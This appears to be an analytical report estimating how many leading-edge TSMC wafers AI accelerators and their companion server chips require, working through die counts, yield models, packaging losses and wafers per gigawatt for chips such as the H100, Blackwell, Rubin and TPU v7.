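# AI demand for leading-edge silicon wafers since 2023 and how fast supply can grow

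## What leading-edge wafers are and why AI needs them

A semiconductor wafer is a thin disc of silicon on which a factory makes many chips at once. The most advanced factories use wafers 300 mm across. Nearly all the chips that train and run large AI models come from these wafers, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of them. AI companies now want more wafers than TSMC can produce. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026*, a semiconductor market survey, links a shortage of the most advanced manufacturing capacity to the growth of AI and edge computing. How fast AI computing power grows for the rest of the decade will depend partly on how many wafers AI needs and how quickly the industry can make more.

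### Wafers, dies, nodes and foundries

A die is a rectangular piece of a wafer that carries one complete circuit. In a phone, the main processor is usually one die, and people use "chip" and "die" interchangeably. A large AI chip may contain several dies in one package, so the number of dies can be two or more times the number of chips. Some dies have defects, and the yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work well enough to use.

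A node is a generation of manufacturing process. Names such as "5 nm" once referred to a dimension on the chip, but today they are only labels. Each new node fits more transistors into the same area and uses less energy per operation. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the chief executive, C.C. Wei, compared A14, a node that TSMC plans to bring into volume production in 2028, with N2, the newest node in production. A14 should cut power by 25 to 30% at the same speed and raise chip density by close to 20%.

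TSMC keeps improving a process after its launch, so nodes come in families. In its 2025 annual report, TSMC describes N4 as an enhanced version of N5 and lists N3E, N3P, N3X and N3C among the variants of N3. Chips labeled "4 nm" therefore belong to the 5 nm generation. heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble* notes that TSMC counts its 4 nm chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell, in its 5 nm revenue.

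From here on, a leading-edge wafer means a logic wafer from TSMC's N5 family, N3 family or N2, or a rival's equivalent. Logic wafers carry circuits that compute, and memory makers produce a different kind of wafer. TSMC reports a wider category, "advanced technologies", which also includes 7 nm. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese-language account of TSMC's October earnings call, reports that N2 brought in 8% of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, the N3 family 33% and the N5 family 28%. Leading-edge wafers therefore made up 69% of TSMC's wafer revenue, and advanced technologies 79%.

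A fab is a factory that makes chips on wafers, and a foundry is a company that runs fabs to make other companies' designs. TSMC pioneered the foundry business in 1987 and sells no chips under its own name. In 2025, it made 12,682 products for 534 customers, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple. These three companies design chips but own no fabs that could make them.

An AI accelerator is a chip designed to train or run AI models. The best-known families are Nvidia's data-center GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPUs (tensor processing units), Amazon's Trainium and AMD's Instinct. Most of the work in a large model is multiplying big tables of numbers, and an accelerator spreads this work over thousands of arithmetic units running in parallel. A denser node fits more of these units onto a die. It also uses less energy per operation, which matters just as much because a data center with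 a fixed power supply can then do more computation. Designers could stay on an older node, but they would need more silicon and electricity for the same work.

### From wafer start to server

Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell-generation GPU, takes a typical path for an accelerator. Nvidia sends the finished design to TSMC, which prepares a set of masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. Production begins with a wafer start, when a blank wafer enters the line. Wafers per month, the usual unit of fab capacity, normally refers to wafer starts.

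Machines then build the circuit layer by layer. They lay down a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive material, project a pattern onto the coating, etch away the film where the pattern leaves it uncovered, and clean the surface. The wafer goes through this cycle dozens of times, first for the transistors and then for the metal wiring above them. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The whole process takes months, and the wafer uses factory capacity all that time before anyone can sell a chip from it.

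A wafer shipment is counted when the finished wafer leaves the fab. In a stable year, starts and shipments are almost equal apart from scrap, but when production is growing, shipments lag behind starts. If a fab raises its starts by 10% each quarter and each wafer spends one quarter inside, shipments in any quarter equal the previous quarter's starts, which are about 9% below current starts. A forecaster who compares one company's starts with another's shipments will introduce an error of this size.

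TSMC shipped 15.0 million wafers in 2025 and had capacity for more than 17 million, measured in 12-inch (300 mm) equivalents, a unit that converts smaller wafers by area. Both numbers cover every process the company runs, including decades-old ones for sensors and power chips, so the gap of about two million wafers is not evidence that leading-edge lines were idle.

After a wafer leaves the fab, probes test each die and a saw separates them. The B300 needs two large logic dies and 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies that feed data to the logic. TSMC joins the logic and memory with a packaging method called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes how the logic dies and HBM stacks lie side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring that allows many short connections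 between them. Manufacturers also count packaging output in wafers, because each wafer holds many interposers, so a figure for "CoWoS wafers" does not directly measure logic wafer output. Shortages of packaging and memory have at times limited accelerator production more than the supply of logic dies has.

The packaged chip goes through a final test. A server manufacturer then mounts it on a board with other accelerators, general-purpose processors (CPUs) and network chips, and ships the server to a data center. Public data on how long these later steps take are scarce. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, a set of estimates of what AI chip designers consume, assumes that they use logic wafers 12 weeks before a chip is sold, and packaging and memory 8 weeks before. Together with the months in the fab, these lags suggest that a wafer started in autumn may well not reach a working server until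 the following spring or summer.

### The nodes that AI accelerators use

Between 2023 and 2025, most AI accelerators were made on TSMC's N5 family of processes. Nvidia's Hopper generation used 4N, a version of TSMC's 4 nm process reserved for Nvidia, and its successor, Blackwell, used the related 4NP. The move to N3 has been more abrupt. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes all the main accelerator families arriving on N3 at about the same time.

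| Accelerator | Designer | TSMC process | Node family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Nvidia | 4N | N5 |
| Blackwell | Nvidia | 4NP | N5 |
| Instinct MI300 | AMD | 5 nm generation for the compute dies | N5 |
| Instinct MI350X | AMD | N3 | N3 |
| TPU v7 | Google | N3E | N3 |
| Trainium3 | Amazon | N3P | N3 |
| Rubin | Nvidia | N3P | N3 |
| Instinct MI400 | AMD | N2 for the compute dies, N3 for others | N2 and N3 |

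Google moved to N3 before Nvidia and Amazon, with TPU v7 already in production in 2025. Amazon started its first Trainium3 wafers in early 2026, and Nvidia began increasing Rubin production that year. Chiam and colleagues expected Blackwell, which uses the older N5 family, to outsell Rubin throughout 2026, so AI has been drawing heavily on both N5 and N3. They expect AI chips to move to N2 later. AMD's MI400 is an early case, but it mixes two nodes in one package, so forecasters have to count its wafers separately for each node.

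TSMC began volume production of N2 in the last quarter of 2025 and has seen strong demand from both smartphone and AI customers, according to its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

### Who else buys these wafers, and who makes them

Until 2026, most demand for the N3 family came from consumer electronics. Apple uses it for its recent iPhone processors and Mac chips, and Qualcomm and MediaTek use it for high-end Android phones. Intel has its own fabs but also buys N3 wafers for its Lunar Lake and Arrow Lake PC processors. Makers of server CPUs and network switches want N3 wafers too, and some of their products go into AI data centers. Nvidia's Vera CPU, which works alongside Rubin, uses N3P wafers, as does some of the equipment that links the accelerators.

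Supply-chain sources cited in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) say that Nvidia and Apple remain the two dominant customers for TSMC's most advanced capacity, and that Amazon's chip unit recently obtained more 3 nm capacity. This competition matters for the estimate because more wafers can go to AI either when TSMC builds capacity or when another customer gives some up.

Manufacturing has much less competition. According to Epoch AI, TSMC has the "vast majority" of world capacity at 3 nm and 5 nm. Samsung and Intel are the only other companies outside China with comparable processes in production. Both brought 2 nm-class products to market in the first quarter of 2026, while TechInsights did not expect the first device with a TSMC 2 nm chip until the third quarter. However, an early launch is weak evidence of how many wafers a company can make each month or at what yield.

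### The question as a calculation

The demand side of the estimate is a multiplication followed by an addition:

**Wafers AI needs per year = accelerators per year × wafers per accelerator + wafers for the other chips in the servers**

In July 2026, TSMC said that agentic AI, in which models use software tools to carry out long tasks, was giving CPUs a larger role in AI data centers again and adding to the demand for silicon.

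The supply side depends on a date:

**Wafers AI can get in a given year = existing capacity + capacity added by then − wafers that other buyers keep**

Silicon intensity, the wafer area that goes into each chip or server, can change estimated wafer demand as much as the sales forecast does. As an illustration, if customers want 6 million accelerators in a year and each wafer provides 20, the accelerators take 300,000 wafers. If the other chips in the servers take 60,000 more, the total is 360,000 wafers a year, or 30,000 per month. If a larger design or a poorer yield then reduces output to 15 accelerators per wafer, the total rises to 460,000 a year, or about 38,000 per month, with no increase in accelerator orders.

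The AI computing power that the industry adds in a year equals the number of wafers used for accelerators, times the number of accelerators per wafer, times the performance of each accelerator. Designers can improve the last two factors, but more wafers have to come from fabs. A forecast that only extends the growth of spending may therefore assume more chips than fabs will make. Chiam and colleagues argue that wafer supply was already limiting the industry in early 2026, and that the large cloud companies would have spent even more on AI if they could have bought the silicon. Customers also can't order capacity at short notice. TSMC said in January 2026 that it now plans with them at least two to three years ahead.

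### Why the definitions come first

Published figures for AI's share of TSMC's production range from about a tenth to more than half, and much of the spread comes from what each figure counts. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the accelerators of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic capacity. For the same year, TSMC reported that AI accelerators brought in a "high-teens percent" of its revenue across old and new nodes, and that high-performance computing brought in 58%. The high-performance computing category also includes PCs, tablets and game consoles, though news articles sometimes treat it as AI alone.

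A rough conversion makes the first two figures easier to compare. The N3 and N5 families together earned 60% of TSMC's wafer revenue in 2025. If accelerators brought in 18% of all revenue, and nearly all of that came from these two families, accelerators made up about 30% (18 ÷ 60) of leading-edge revenue. This is almost three times Epoch AI's figure for their share of wafers. Some gap is expected, because accelerator revenue can include packaging and TSMC may count designers that Epoch AI leaves out. These differences may not explain the whole gap, and a forecaster should check the price per wafer before converting one figure into the other.

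The choice of which nodes and chips to count has an even larger effect. Chiam and colleagues put AI at just under 60% of N3 output in 2026, counting host CPUs and network chips but not the N5 family. The difference matters for forecasts because a buyer with 11% of the wafers could in theory grow ninefold by outbidding everyone else, before any company builds a new fab, while a buyer with 60% could grow by a factor of only about 1.7.

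## Working out how many wafers one AI chip takes

The number of wafers an AI chip takes depends on how many dies fit on a wafer, what share of them work, how many dies each chip uses, and what share of chips fail during packaging. Nvidia's H100, the main product of the Hopper generation, is the easiest to calculate because it has a single logic die with a published area of 814 mm² (NVIDIA, 2022). Its successors have two large dies each, and Nvidia has not published their areas.

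### Fitting dies on a wafer

A common approximation for the number of complete dies on a wafer is:

**N ≈ πd²/(4S) − πd/√(2S)**

Here d is the diameter of the wafer and S is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, which gives 86.8 for a 300 mm wafer and an H100 die. Some of those dies would hang over the edge, because dies are rectangular and wafers are round. The second term estimates this loss by dividing the wafer's circumference by the diagonal of a square die of the same area, which gives 23.4. Subtracting this leaves about 63 candidates, meaning complete dies that may or may not work.

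Larger dies waste more of the wafer's edge. Edge loss is 27% of the first term for the H100 and 9% for a 100 mm² die, roughly the size of a phone processor.

*Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas* (de Vries, 2005) provides coefficients that make formulas of this kind more accurate by fitting them to exact counts for different die areas and shapes. The version above also ignores the saw lanes between dies and the unusable rim of the wafer. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the technical notes behind its estimates of chip components, assumes a loss of 3 mm at the edge. Setting d to 294 mm to account for this lowers the H100's count from 63 to 60, or about 5%, which is small compared with the uncertainty about yield.

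### Estimating the yield

Particles and process faults leave defects on every wafer. The simplest yield model assumes that defects land at random and that a single one ruins a die:

**Y = exp(−A × D)**

A is the area of the die in square centimeters, and D is the defect density, the average number of defects per square centimeter. A die has A × D defects on average, and the formula gives the probability that it has none. Defect densities are almost always given per square centimeter, so A for the H100 is 8.14 cm².

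TSMC rarely publishes defect densities, but it did for N5 in 2020. According to AnandTech's *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’*, the process then had 0.10 to 0.11 defects per cm², and TSMC expected to get below 0.10 as production increased. At 0.10, an H100 die has 0.81 defects on average and a 44% chance of having none, so about 28 of the wafer's 63 candidate dies would be defect-free. On the same wafer, 90% of 100 mm² dies would be defect-free.

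A yield percentage therefore means little without a die size. Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, made this objection to press reports about N2, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 2nm Trial Yield Reportedly Exceeds 60%*. If a 60% yield referred to a 100 mm² test die, the defect density would be 0.51 per cm², and fewer than 2% of H100-sized dies on that process would be defect-free.

The choice of yield model also affects the estimate. AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* puts the yield of a 100 mm² die at 32% when there are 1.271 defects per cm², while the exponential formula gives 28%. The 32% figure matches Murphy's model, which lets the defect density vary from place to place. Clustered defects often hit the same die and leave others clean, which raises the yield. For the H100 at 0.10 defects per cm², Murphy's model gives 47% instead of 44%.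 Another formula, in the University of North Dakota's *Chip Manufacturing Process*, is 1/(1 + D × A)ⁿ, where n depends on the number of critical process steps. With n = 1, it gives 55% for the H100. A forecaster should check which formula goes with a published defect density before using it.

Most public evidence on defects at the newer nodes is relative. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* covers an April 2025 TSMC presentation that showed N2 with fewer defects than N3, N5 and N7 had at the same stage of development. This is a good sign for N2, but it doesn't give a value of D for the formula.

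### Selling chips with parts switched off

Many dies with a defect can still be sold. Nvidia builds a GPU from repeated blocks called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), and it can switch off a faulty one. The full H100 die has 144 SMs. The main server version uses 132, and a slower version on a plug-in card uses 114. Both versions also use only five of the six possible memory stacks and 50 of the 60 megabytes of cache, so they can tolerate some faults in those parts of the die too.

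Other large chips also have spares. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's new Blackwell AI GPU raises some tricky questions* describes a gaming card that uses 128 of the 144 SMs on its die. Nvidia's Vera CPU uses 88 of the 91 cores on its die, according to *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026).

The model can include spares by dividing the die into an area that has spares and a critical area that has none. Only a defect in the critical area ruins the die, so the usable yield is exp(−critical area × D). Nvidia doesn't publish the split. If spares cover 60% of an H100 die, the critical area is 3.26 cm² and the usable yield at 0.10 defects per cm² is 72%. The wafer then provides about 45 usable dies instead of 28. The usable yield is 61% if spares cover 40% of the die and 85% if they cover 80%.

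This calculation assumes that a chip always has enough spares to cover its defects. That is reasonable because the area with spares has about half a defect on average, and the server version of the H100 can lose six pairs of SMs.

According to Epoch AI, die yields at advanced nodes typically range from 50 to 85%, with larger dies at the lower end. A usable yield of 72% for the H100 fits this range, though it would be too high for a new process with many defects.

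### From dies to finished chips

Packaging causes a further loss, because when the CoWoS step fails, TSMC loses the logic dies along with the rest of the package. Epoch AI puts the yield at 95 to 99% for CoWoS-S, the simpler variant used in Hopper chips and TPUs. Blackwell uses the more complex CoWoS-L. Its yield was low at first and improved after TSMC changed a mask in 2024, but Epoch AI still assumes a lower yield than for CoWoS-S.

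The full conversion is:

**Good chips per wafer = candidate dies × usable yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per chip**

For the H100, with a packaging yield of 97%, this is 63 × 0.72 × 0.97 ÷ 1, or 44 chips per wafer. A thousand H100s take about 23 wafers.

A chip with two dies needs twice as many wafers as a chip with one die, but the die yield enters the formula only once because the manufacturer tests dies before packaging and throws out the bad ones. If TSMC packaged untested pairs at a 72% die yield, both dies would work in only 52% of them (0.72 × 0.72).

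The table repeats the calculation for three newer chips. To make them comparable, it uses 0.10 defects per cm² throughout, although N3 may well have more.

| | H100 | Blackwell | Rubin | TPU v7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of each compute die | 814 mm² (disclosed) | about 820 mm² (estimated) | about 820 mm² (estimated) | about 440 mm² (estimated) |
| Compute dies per package | 1 (disclosed) | 2 (disclosed) | 2 (disclosed) | 2 (disclosed) |
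| Node | 4N (disclosed) | 4NP (disclosed) | N3P (reported) | N3E (reported) |
| Candidate dies per wafer | 63 | 63 | 63 | 129 |
| Usable die yield (estimated) | 72% | 72% | 72% | 64% |
| Packaging yield (estimated) | 97% | 93% | 93% | 97% |
| Good packages per wafer | 44 | 21 | 21 | 40 |
| Wafers per thousand chips | 23 | 47 | 47 | 25 |

Nvidia calls the Blackwell dies "reticle-sized", meaning about as large as a lithography machine can print. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* takes this to mean over 800 mm² each. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) gives about 800 mm² per die for Rubin. Rubin also has smaller input/output (I/O) dies, which the table leaves out. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Rubin GPU, Vera CPU rumors* reports that TSMC makes these dies on a 5 nm process, so they would add N5 wafers but no N3 wafers.

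The TPU's die area is the weakest input in the table because it is estimated from photographs. The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* (2025) used them to estimate that the two compute dies together are slightly larger than the reticle limit. The table also assumes that the TPU has no spares. Each of its dies has one large TensorCore, the unit that multiplies matrices, so Google can't switch off a faulty core the way Nvidia can switch off one of its 144 SMs. Google may have built smaller spare parts into the core, in which case the yield would be higher.

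### Why each chip takes more silicon

Lithography machines print a wafer one field at a time through a mask, also called a reticle. A normal die has to fit in one field, which limits its area to about 858 mm² (the reticle limit). According to Readly (2024), Nvidia's A100 was already 826 mm² on TSMC's 7 nm process, so the H100 could not be much larger. It still had about 50% more transistors than the A100, 80 billion against 54 billion, because its newer process was denser.

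Nvidia could not repeat this with Blackwell. It stayed with an improved 4 nm process and put two dies into each package because, according to The Next Platform, it could not use TSMC's 3 nm process at the time. Chiam and colleagues write that the first version of the 3 nm process had yield problems and cost too much for the density it offered. By Nvidia's count, Blackwell has 2.6 times as many transistors as Hopper. The second die accounts for a factor of 2, and extra transistors on each die for only 1.3.

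Rubin moved to 3 nm, and its transistor count rose by about 60%, to 336 billion according to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis notes that the I/O dies helped by freeing space on the main dies for computing. Future nodes offer smaller density gains. TSMC expects A14 to be 20% denser than N2, which is far below the growth in computing that Nvidia aims for in each generation. Designers have to get the rest from better circuits, higher clock speeds or more silicon.

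Google used two dies partly to reduce cost. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* says the change made the chip cheaper and more efficient to manufacture, and the yield model shows why. Even if TSMC could print a single 880 mm² die, which would exceed the reticle limit, a wafer would provide only about 24 working dies without spares. With two 440 mm² dies per chip, a wafer provides enough working dies for 41 chips before packaging losses. This comparison leaves out the extra area that connects the two dies.

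Packaging limits may stop designers from adding dies for now. TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) cites sources who expected Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, to have two GPU dies per package instead of the rumored four, with no change in the number of wafers TSMC starts. In August 2026, HWCooling reported that Nvidia had canceled a four-die version because of technical problems. If Nvidia sells the same dies in twice as many packages, the number of "chips" doubles but wafer demand stays the same.

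Forecasters should therefore check whether a sales figure counts dies or packages, because Nvidia has changed its definition of a GPU. Chu and colleagues explain that Nvidia first called its Rubin rack NVL144, counting each compute die as a GPU, and later renamed it NVL72, counting each package. Applying the table's 47 wafers per thousand packages to a count of dies would double the estimate.

### Computing per wafer

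A Rubin takes about twice as much leading-edge silicon as an H100 but does far more than twice the work. How much more depends on the number format. AI chips can calculate with 16-bit (BF16), 8-bit (FP8) or 4-bit (FP4) numbers. Shorter numbers are less precise but need less circuitry, so the same chip area can do more operations per second.

In the next table, one petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second. The H100's speeds come from Lockwood's technical notes, and the TPU's FP8 speed comes from Google (2025). The Rubin figures are Blackwell's speeds in the GB200 system, scaled up by the increases in Chu and colleagues' analysis.

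| Chip | FP8 per chip (petaflops) | FP8 per wafer | BF16 per chip (petaflops) | BF16 per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.98 | 87 | 0.99 | 44 |
| Blackwell | 5 | 105 | 2.5 | 53 |
| Rubin | 17.5 | 368 | 4 | 84 |
| TPU v7 | 4.6 | 185 | 2.3 | 92 |

Blackwell made each chip 2.5 times faster than the H100 in FP8 but raised computing per wafer by only about 20%, since each chip took twice the silicon. Rubin raises computing per wafer to 3.5 times Blackwell's. Supplying 1,000 petaflops of FP8 takes about 11 wafers of H100s, 10 of Blackwells or 3 of Rubins.

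Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell in FP4 and FP8 because Nvidia increased the number of SMs from 160 to 224 (a factor of 1.4), doubled the operations per SM in each clock cycle, and raised the clock speed by 25%. The doubling does not apply to BF16, where Rubin is only about 1.6 times as fast. A company that still trains in BF16 therefore saves far fewer wafers by switching to Rubin than one that can use FP8.

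These are peak speeds, and real workloads often fall short of them. Nvidia says memory limits the phase in which a model generates its answer. Rubin's memory bandwidth is about 2.8 times Blackwell's, so the gain per wafer in that phase is probably closer to 2.8 than to 3.5. Nvidia also advertises "up to 50 petaflops" of FP4 for Rubin, compared with 35 for ordinary dense calculations. The higher speed depends on skipping zeros in the data, and Chu and colleagues report that many engineers doubt this will work well in practice, so the lower number is safer for estimating wafers.

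More computing per wafer reduces wafer demand only if customers' orders for computing grow more slowly than computing per wafer. If computing per wafer rises 3.5 times and customers want five times as much computing, they need about 40% more wafers. Those wafers also have to come from the N3 lines, so spare N5 capacity can't replace them.

### How errors carry through

The factors in the conversion multiply, so a 10% error in yield changes the number of chips per wafer by 10%. For Nvidia's large chips, uncertainty about yield affects the result much more than uncertainty about die area. If Blackwell's usable yield is in Epoch AI's range of 50 to 85%, a wafer provides 15 to 25 good chips, and a million chips take 40,000 to 68,000 wafers. Defect densities of 0.05 to 0.20 per cm² produce almost the same range if spares cover 60% of the die. The die area must be between about 800 mm² and the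 reticle limit, and varying it within those bounds only moves the result between 46,000 and 51,000 wafers.

Die area matters more for the TPU because the reticle limit doesn't determine it. If each die were 600 mm² instead of 440 mm², a wafer would provide 24 good chips instead of 40. A larger die reduces both the number of dies per wafer and the share that work, so a 36% increase in area raises wafer use per chip by about two thirds.

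Epoch AI handles these uncertainties by giving each input a range and drawing from the ranges 10,000 times. This works well for independent errors. But a wrong defect density for N3 would shift the estimates for Rubin, the TPU and every other chip on that node in the same direction, so adding up more chips would not average out the error.

Industry estimates suggest that the table may greatly overstate how many AI chips TSMC can get from each N3 wafer. Chiam and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of the 437,000 N3 wafers planned for smartphones in 2026 went to AI, TSMC could make about 0.7 million more Rubins or 1.5 million more TPU v7s. This is about 6 Rubins or 14 TPUs per wafer, compared with 21 and 40 in the table.

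Kandek (2026), in notes on an interview with Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, reports an estimate that one gigawatt of Rubin GPUs requires about 55,000 3 nm wafers and 6,000 5 nm wafers. A Rubin can draw up to 2,300 watts, so a gigawatt could run at most 435,000 of them at full power, or about 8 per 3 nm wafer. Cooling and the rest of the server also draw power, which would lower this number. The two estimates agree, but both come from SemiAnalysis, so they count as one piece of evidence.

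The TPU gap would disappear if each die were about 800 mm², nearly twice the size the photographs suggest. Die area can't explain the gap for Rubin because its dies are already at the reticle limit. If yield were the whole explanation, only about 22% of Rubin's dies would be usable, well below Epoch AI's range. It seems more likely that N3 yields are somewhat lower than the table assumes and that SemiAnalysis also counts other 3 nm chips in the server, such as CPUs and switches.

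Until better data on N3 yields appear, a forecaster could use 47 wafers per thousand Rubins as a low estimate and SemiAnalysis's figure of about 160 as a high one. The high figure may already include wafers for CPUs and switches, so adding them separately could count them twice.

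## Adding the other chips in an AI server

Accelerators need CPUs to prepare their data and run ordinary software, switch chips to carry traffic between them, and network cards to connect each server to the rest of the data center. In Nvidia's newest systems, most of these other chips come from the same N3 lines as the GPUs, so a Rubin system needs considerably more leading-edge silicon than its GPUs alone.

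### Counting the chips in three Nvidia systems

A typical Hopper server has eight H100s, two CPUs, four NVSwitch chips that link the GPUs, and eight network cards. Besides the GPUs, only the switches are certain to use leading-edge wafers. At the Hot Chips conference in 2022, Nvidia described the switch as a 294 mm² die on the 4N process. Intel's server CPUs from that period use its own older process, but some manufacturers chose AMD CPUs, which added N5 dies. Nvidia's ConnectX-7 network cards use a 7 nm process.

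With Blackwell, Nvidia moved most of its sales from eight-GPU servers to whole racks. A GB200 NVL72 rack links 72 GPUs closely enough that they work as one machine. It also has 36 of Nvidia's Grace CPUs, made on the 4N process, and 18 NVLink switch chips, made on 4NP.

The Vera Rubin NVL72 keeps the same layout but has twice as many switch chips and network cards. Chu and colleagues describe a compute tray with four Rubin GPUs, two Vera CPUs and eight ConnectX-9 network cards. A rack holds 18 of these trays.

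| | Hopper server | GB200 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 8 (4N) | 72 (4NP) | 72 (N3P) |
| CPUs | 2 (usually not leading-edge) | 36 Grace (4N) | 36 Vera (N3P) |
| Switch chips linking the GPUs | 4 (4N) | 18 (4NP) | 36 (N3) |
| Network cards | 8 (7 nm) | 72 (7 nm) | 144 (probably N3) |

Nvidia's reference design adds a BlueField-4 to each tray. This processor handles networking and storage for the main CPU, and it reuses the Grace die, which is made on an N5-family process. Chu and colleagues expect most of the large cloud companies to replace it with their own design or a plain network card, so a rack may contain from zero to 18 of these Grace dies.

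Companion silicon has grown faster than GPU silicon. In a Hopper server, each 814 mm² GPU comes with half a switch chip, or about 147 mm², which adds 18%. Nvidia hasn't published die areas for the later CPUs and switches, but the reticle limit caps their size. Assuming each is no larger than a GPU die, they add at most 38% in a GB200 rack. In a Vera Rubin rack, they add at most 50%, plus the smaller chiplets in the Vera package.

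### Chips outside the rack and under the memory

The network between racks also needs switch chips. The newest, Nvidia's Spectrum-6 and Broadcom's Tomahawk 6, both use N3, according to Chiam and colleagues. Bandwidth gives a rough estimate of how many are needed. Each Rubin in an NVL72 rack has 1.6 terabits per second of connections outside the rack, and a Spectrum-6 handles 102.4 terabits per second, enough for 64 Rubins.

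In a network with two layers of switches, each GPU's traffic uses two connections on the first layer (one in, one out) and one on the second, so 64 GPUs need three switch chips. A third layer raises this to five. If the operator provides full bandwidth at every layer, a rack's share is 3.4 chips in a two-layer network and 5.6 in a three-layer one.

Most of the long links in this network are optical. A transceiver at each end converts electrical signals to light and back, and a digital signal processor (DSP) inside it corrects errors in the signal. Chiam and colleagues write that Rubin systems are the first to adopt 3 nm DSPs. Each GPU needs four transceivers if the network has two layers of switches, and six if it has three. That makes 288 to 432 DSPs per rack if each handles 1.6 terabits per second.

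Real networks will often have fewer transceivers. Some operators use copper cables for short links, and others are starting to buy switches with the optics built into the chip package, which eliminates most of the transceivers.

Each stack of HBM also sits on a logic die called the base die. Memory makers used their own memory processes for these dies until HBM4, the generation in Rubin. Samsung now makes its HBM4 base dies on its own 4 nm process, while SK Hynix reportedly buys its base dies from TSMC on a 12 nm process. Neither choice uses TSMC's leading-edge lines, though Samsung's dies take some of the capacity that it could offer to TSMC's customers. A Rubin has eight stacks, so if each base die were 120 mm² and all came from a 4 nm line, the base dies for a thousand Rubins would take roughly 17 wafers.

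### Why this silicon is growing

Part of the growth comes from Nvidia's designs. Vera has 16 more active cores than Grace and 2.2 times as many transistors. Its compute die is reticle-sized, and it has separate chiplets for memory and input/output. All of these dies use N3P.

The number of NVLink switch chips doubled because each Rubin GPU exchanges data with the other GPUs twice as fast as a Blackwell does, while each switch chip has the same total bandwidth as before. Nvidia gives the Rubin's speed as 3.6 terabytes per second across both directions, or 14.4 terabits per second in each. The 72 GPUs together need 1,037 terabits per second in each direction, which takes 36 chips at 28.8 terabits per second per chip. If Nvidia doubles the speed again, it will need either twice as many chips or chips that carry twice as much.

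Changes in how people use AI are also raising demand for CPUs. Most of a chatbot's computation runs on the GPU. An agent also runs code, searches files, opens web pages and waits for test results, and most of this work runs on CPUs. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores, needs CPUs to run the practice environments. For these reasons, Chiam and colleagues expect the number of CPUs per GPU to rise gradually.

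Nvidia now also sells racks that contain only Vera CPUs and racks of Groq 3 chips for running trained models. The chip counts above exclude both, although SiliconANGLE lists the CPU rack as part of the same platform as the NVL72. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes a 40-rack system that combines both types with NVL72 racks, so multiplying the NVL72's chip list by the number of racks in such a system will give the wrong chip count.

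TSMC's comments support the view that CPU demand is rising, though without numbers. On the July 2026 earnings call, Wei said that almost all CPU designers are TSMC customers, whether they use the x86, Arm or RISC-V architecture. When an analyst asked how growth in CPUs compared with growth in accelerators, Wei declined to give a figure. He said that both use the same leading-edge technologies and that TSMC works with customers to balance the supply of wafers between the two.

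On the October call, Wei named CPUs for agents and network chips as sources of additional silicon demand, according to 张. 东方财富网's *台积电：预计Q4需求持续强劲 AI智能体的CPU需求远超目前供应能力* (2026), a short summary of the call, says that CPU demand from agents is growing and that demand is still far above what TSMC can supply. The shortage probably extends beyond the CPUs mentioned in that headline, since 郑's *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (2026) reports that Wei described a large gap between supply and demand for wafers in general. Customers kept raising their orders, and Wei could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow.

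CPU makers may have an advantage in getting these wafers. Patel said in a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, that TSMC is more willing to give N3 capacity to Amazon's Graviton CPU than to its Trainium accelerator because it sees CPUs as a steadier business. If so, TSMC won't necessarily shift N3 capacity from CPUs to accelerators in a shortage.

### Wafers per gigawatt

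AI companies often describe their plans in gigawatts of data-center power, so forecasters need to convert gigawatts into wafers. Patel estimates that one gigawatt of Rubins requires about 55,000 wafers on 3 nm and 6,000 on 5 nm. In the March interview, he also estimated about 170,000 wafers for DRAM, the memory used in HBM and alongside CPUs.

Patel gave these as totals, without a yield, a number of GPUs or a split between chips. Earlier in the conversation, he said that most of Nvidia's CPUs, switches and network cards would be on 3 nm by the end of 2026, so the 55,000 wafers probably include them. The 5 nm wafers could be for the I/O dies in the Rubin package and the Grace dies in BlueField-4.

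The missing number of GPUs can be estimated from the power each rack uses. Chu and colleagues put a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack at 180 to 220 kilowatts, depending on the power setting. One gigawatt could therefore supply 4,500 to 5,600 racks, which would hold 330,000 to 400,000 GPUs. The table shows Patel's totals divided by these GPU counts.

| | Per rack | Per thousand GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| N3 wafers | 10 to 12 | 138 to 168 |
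| N5-family wafers | 1.1 to 1.3 | 15 to 18 |
| DRAM wafers | 31 to 37 | 425 to 520 |

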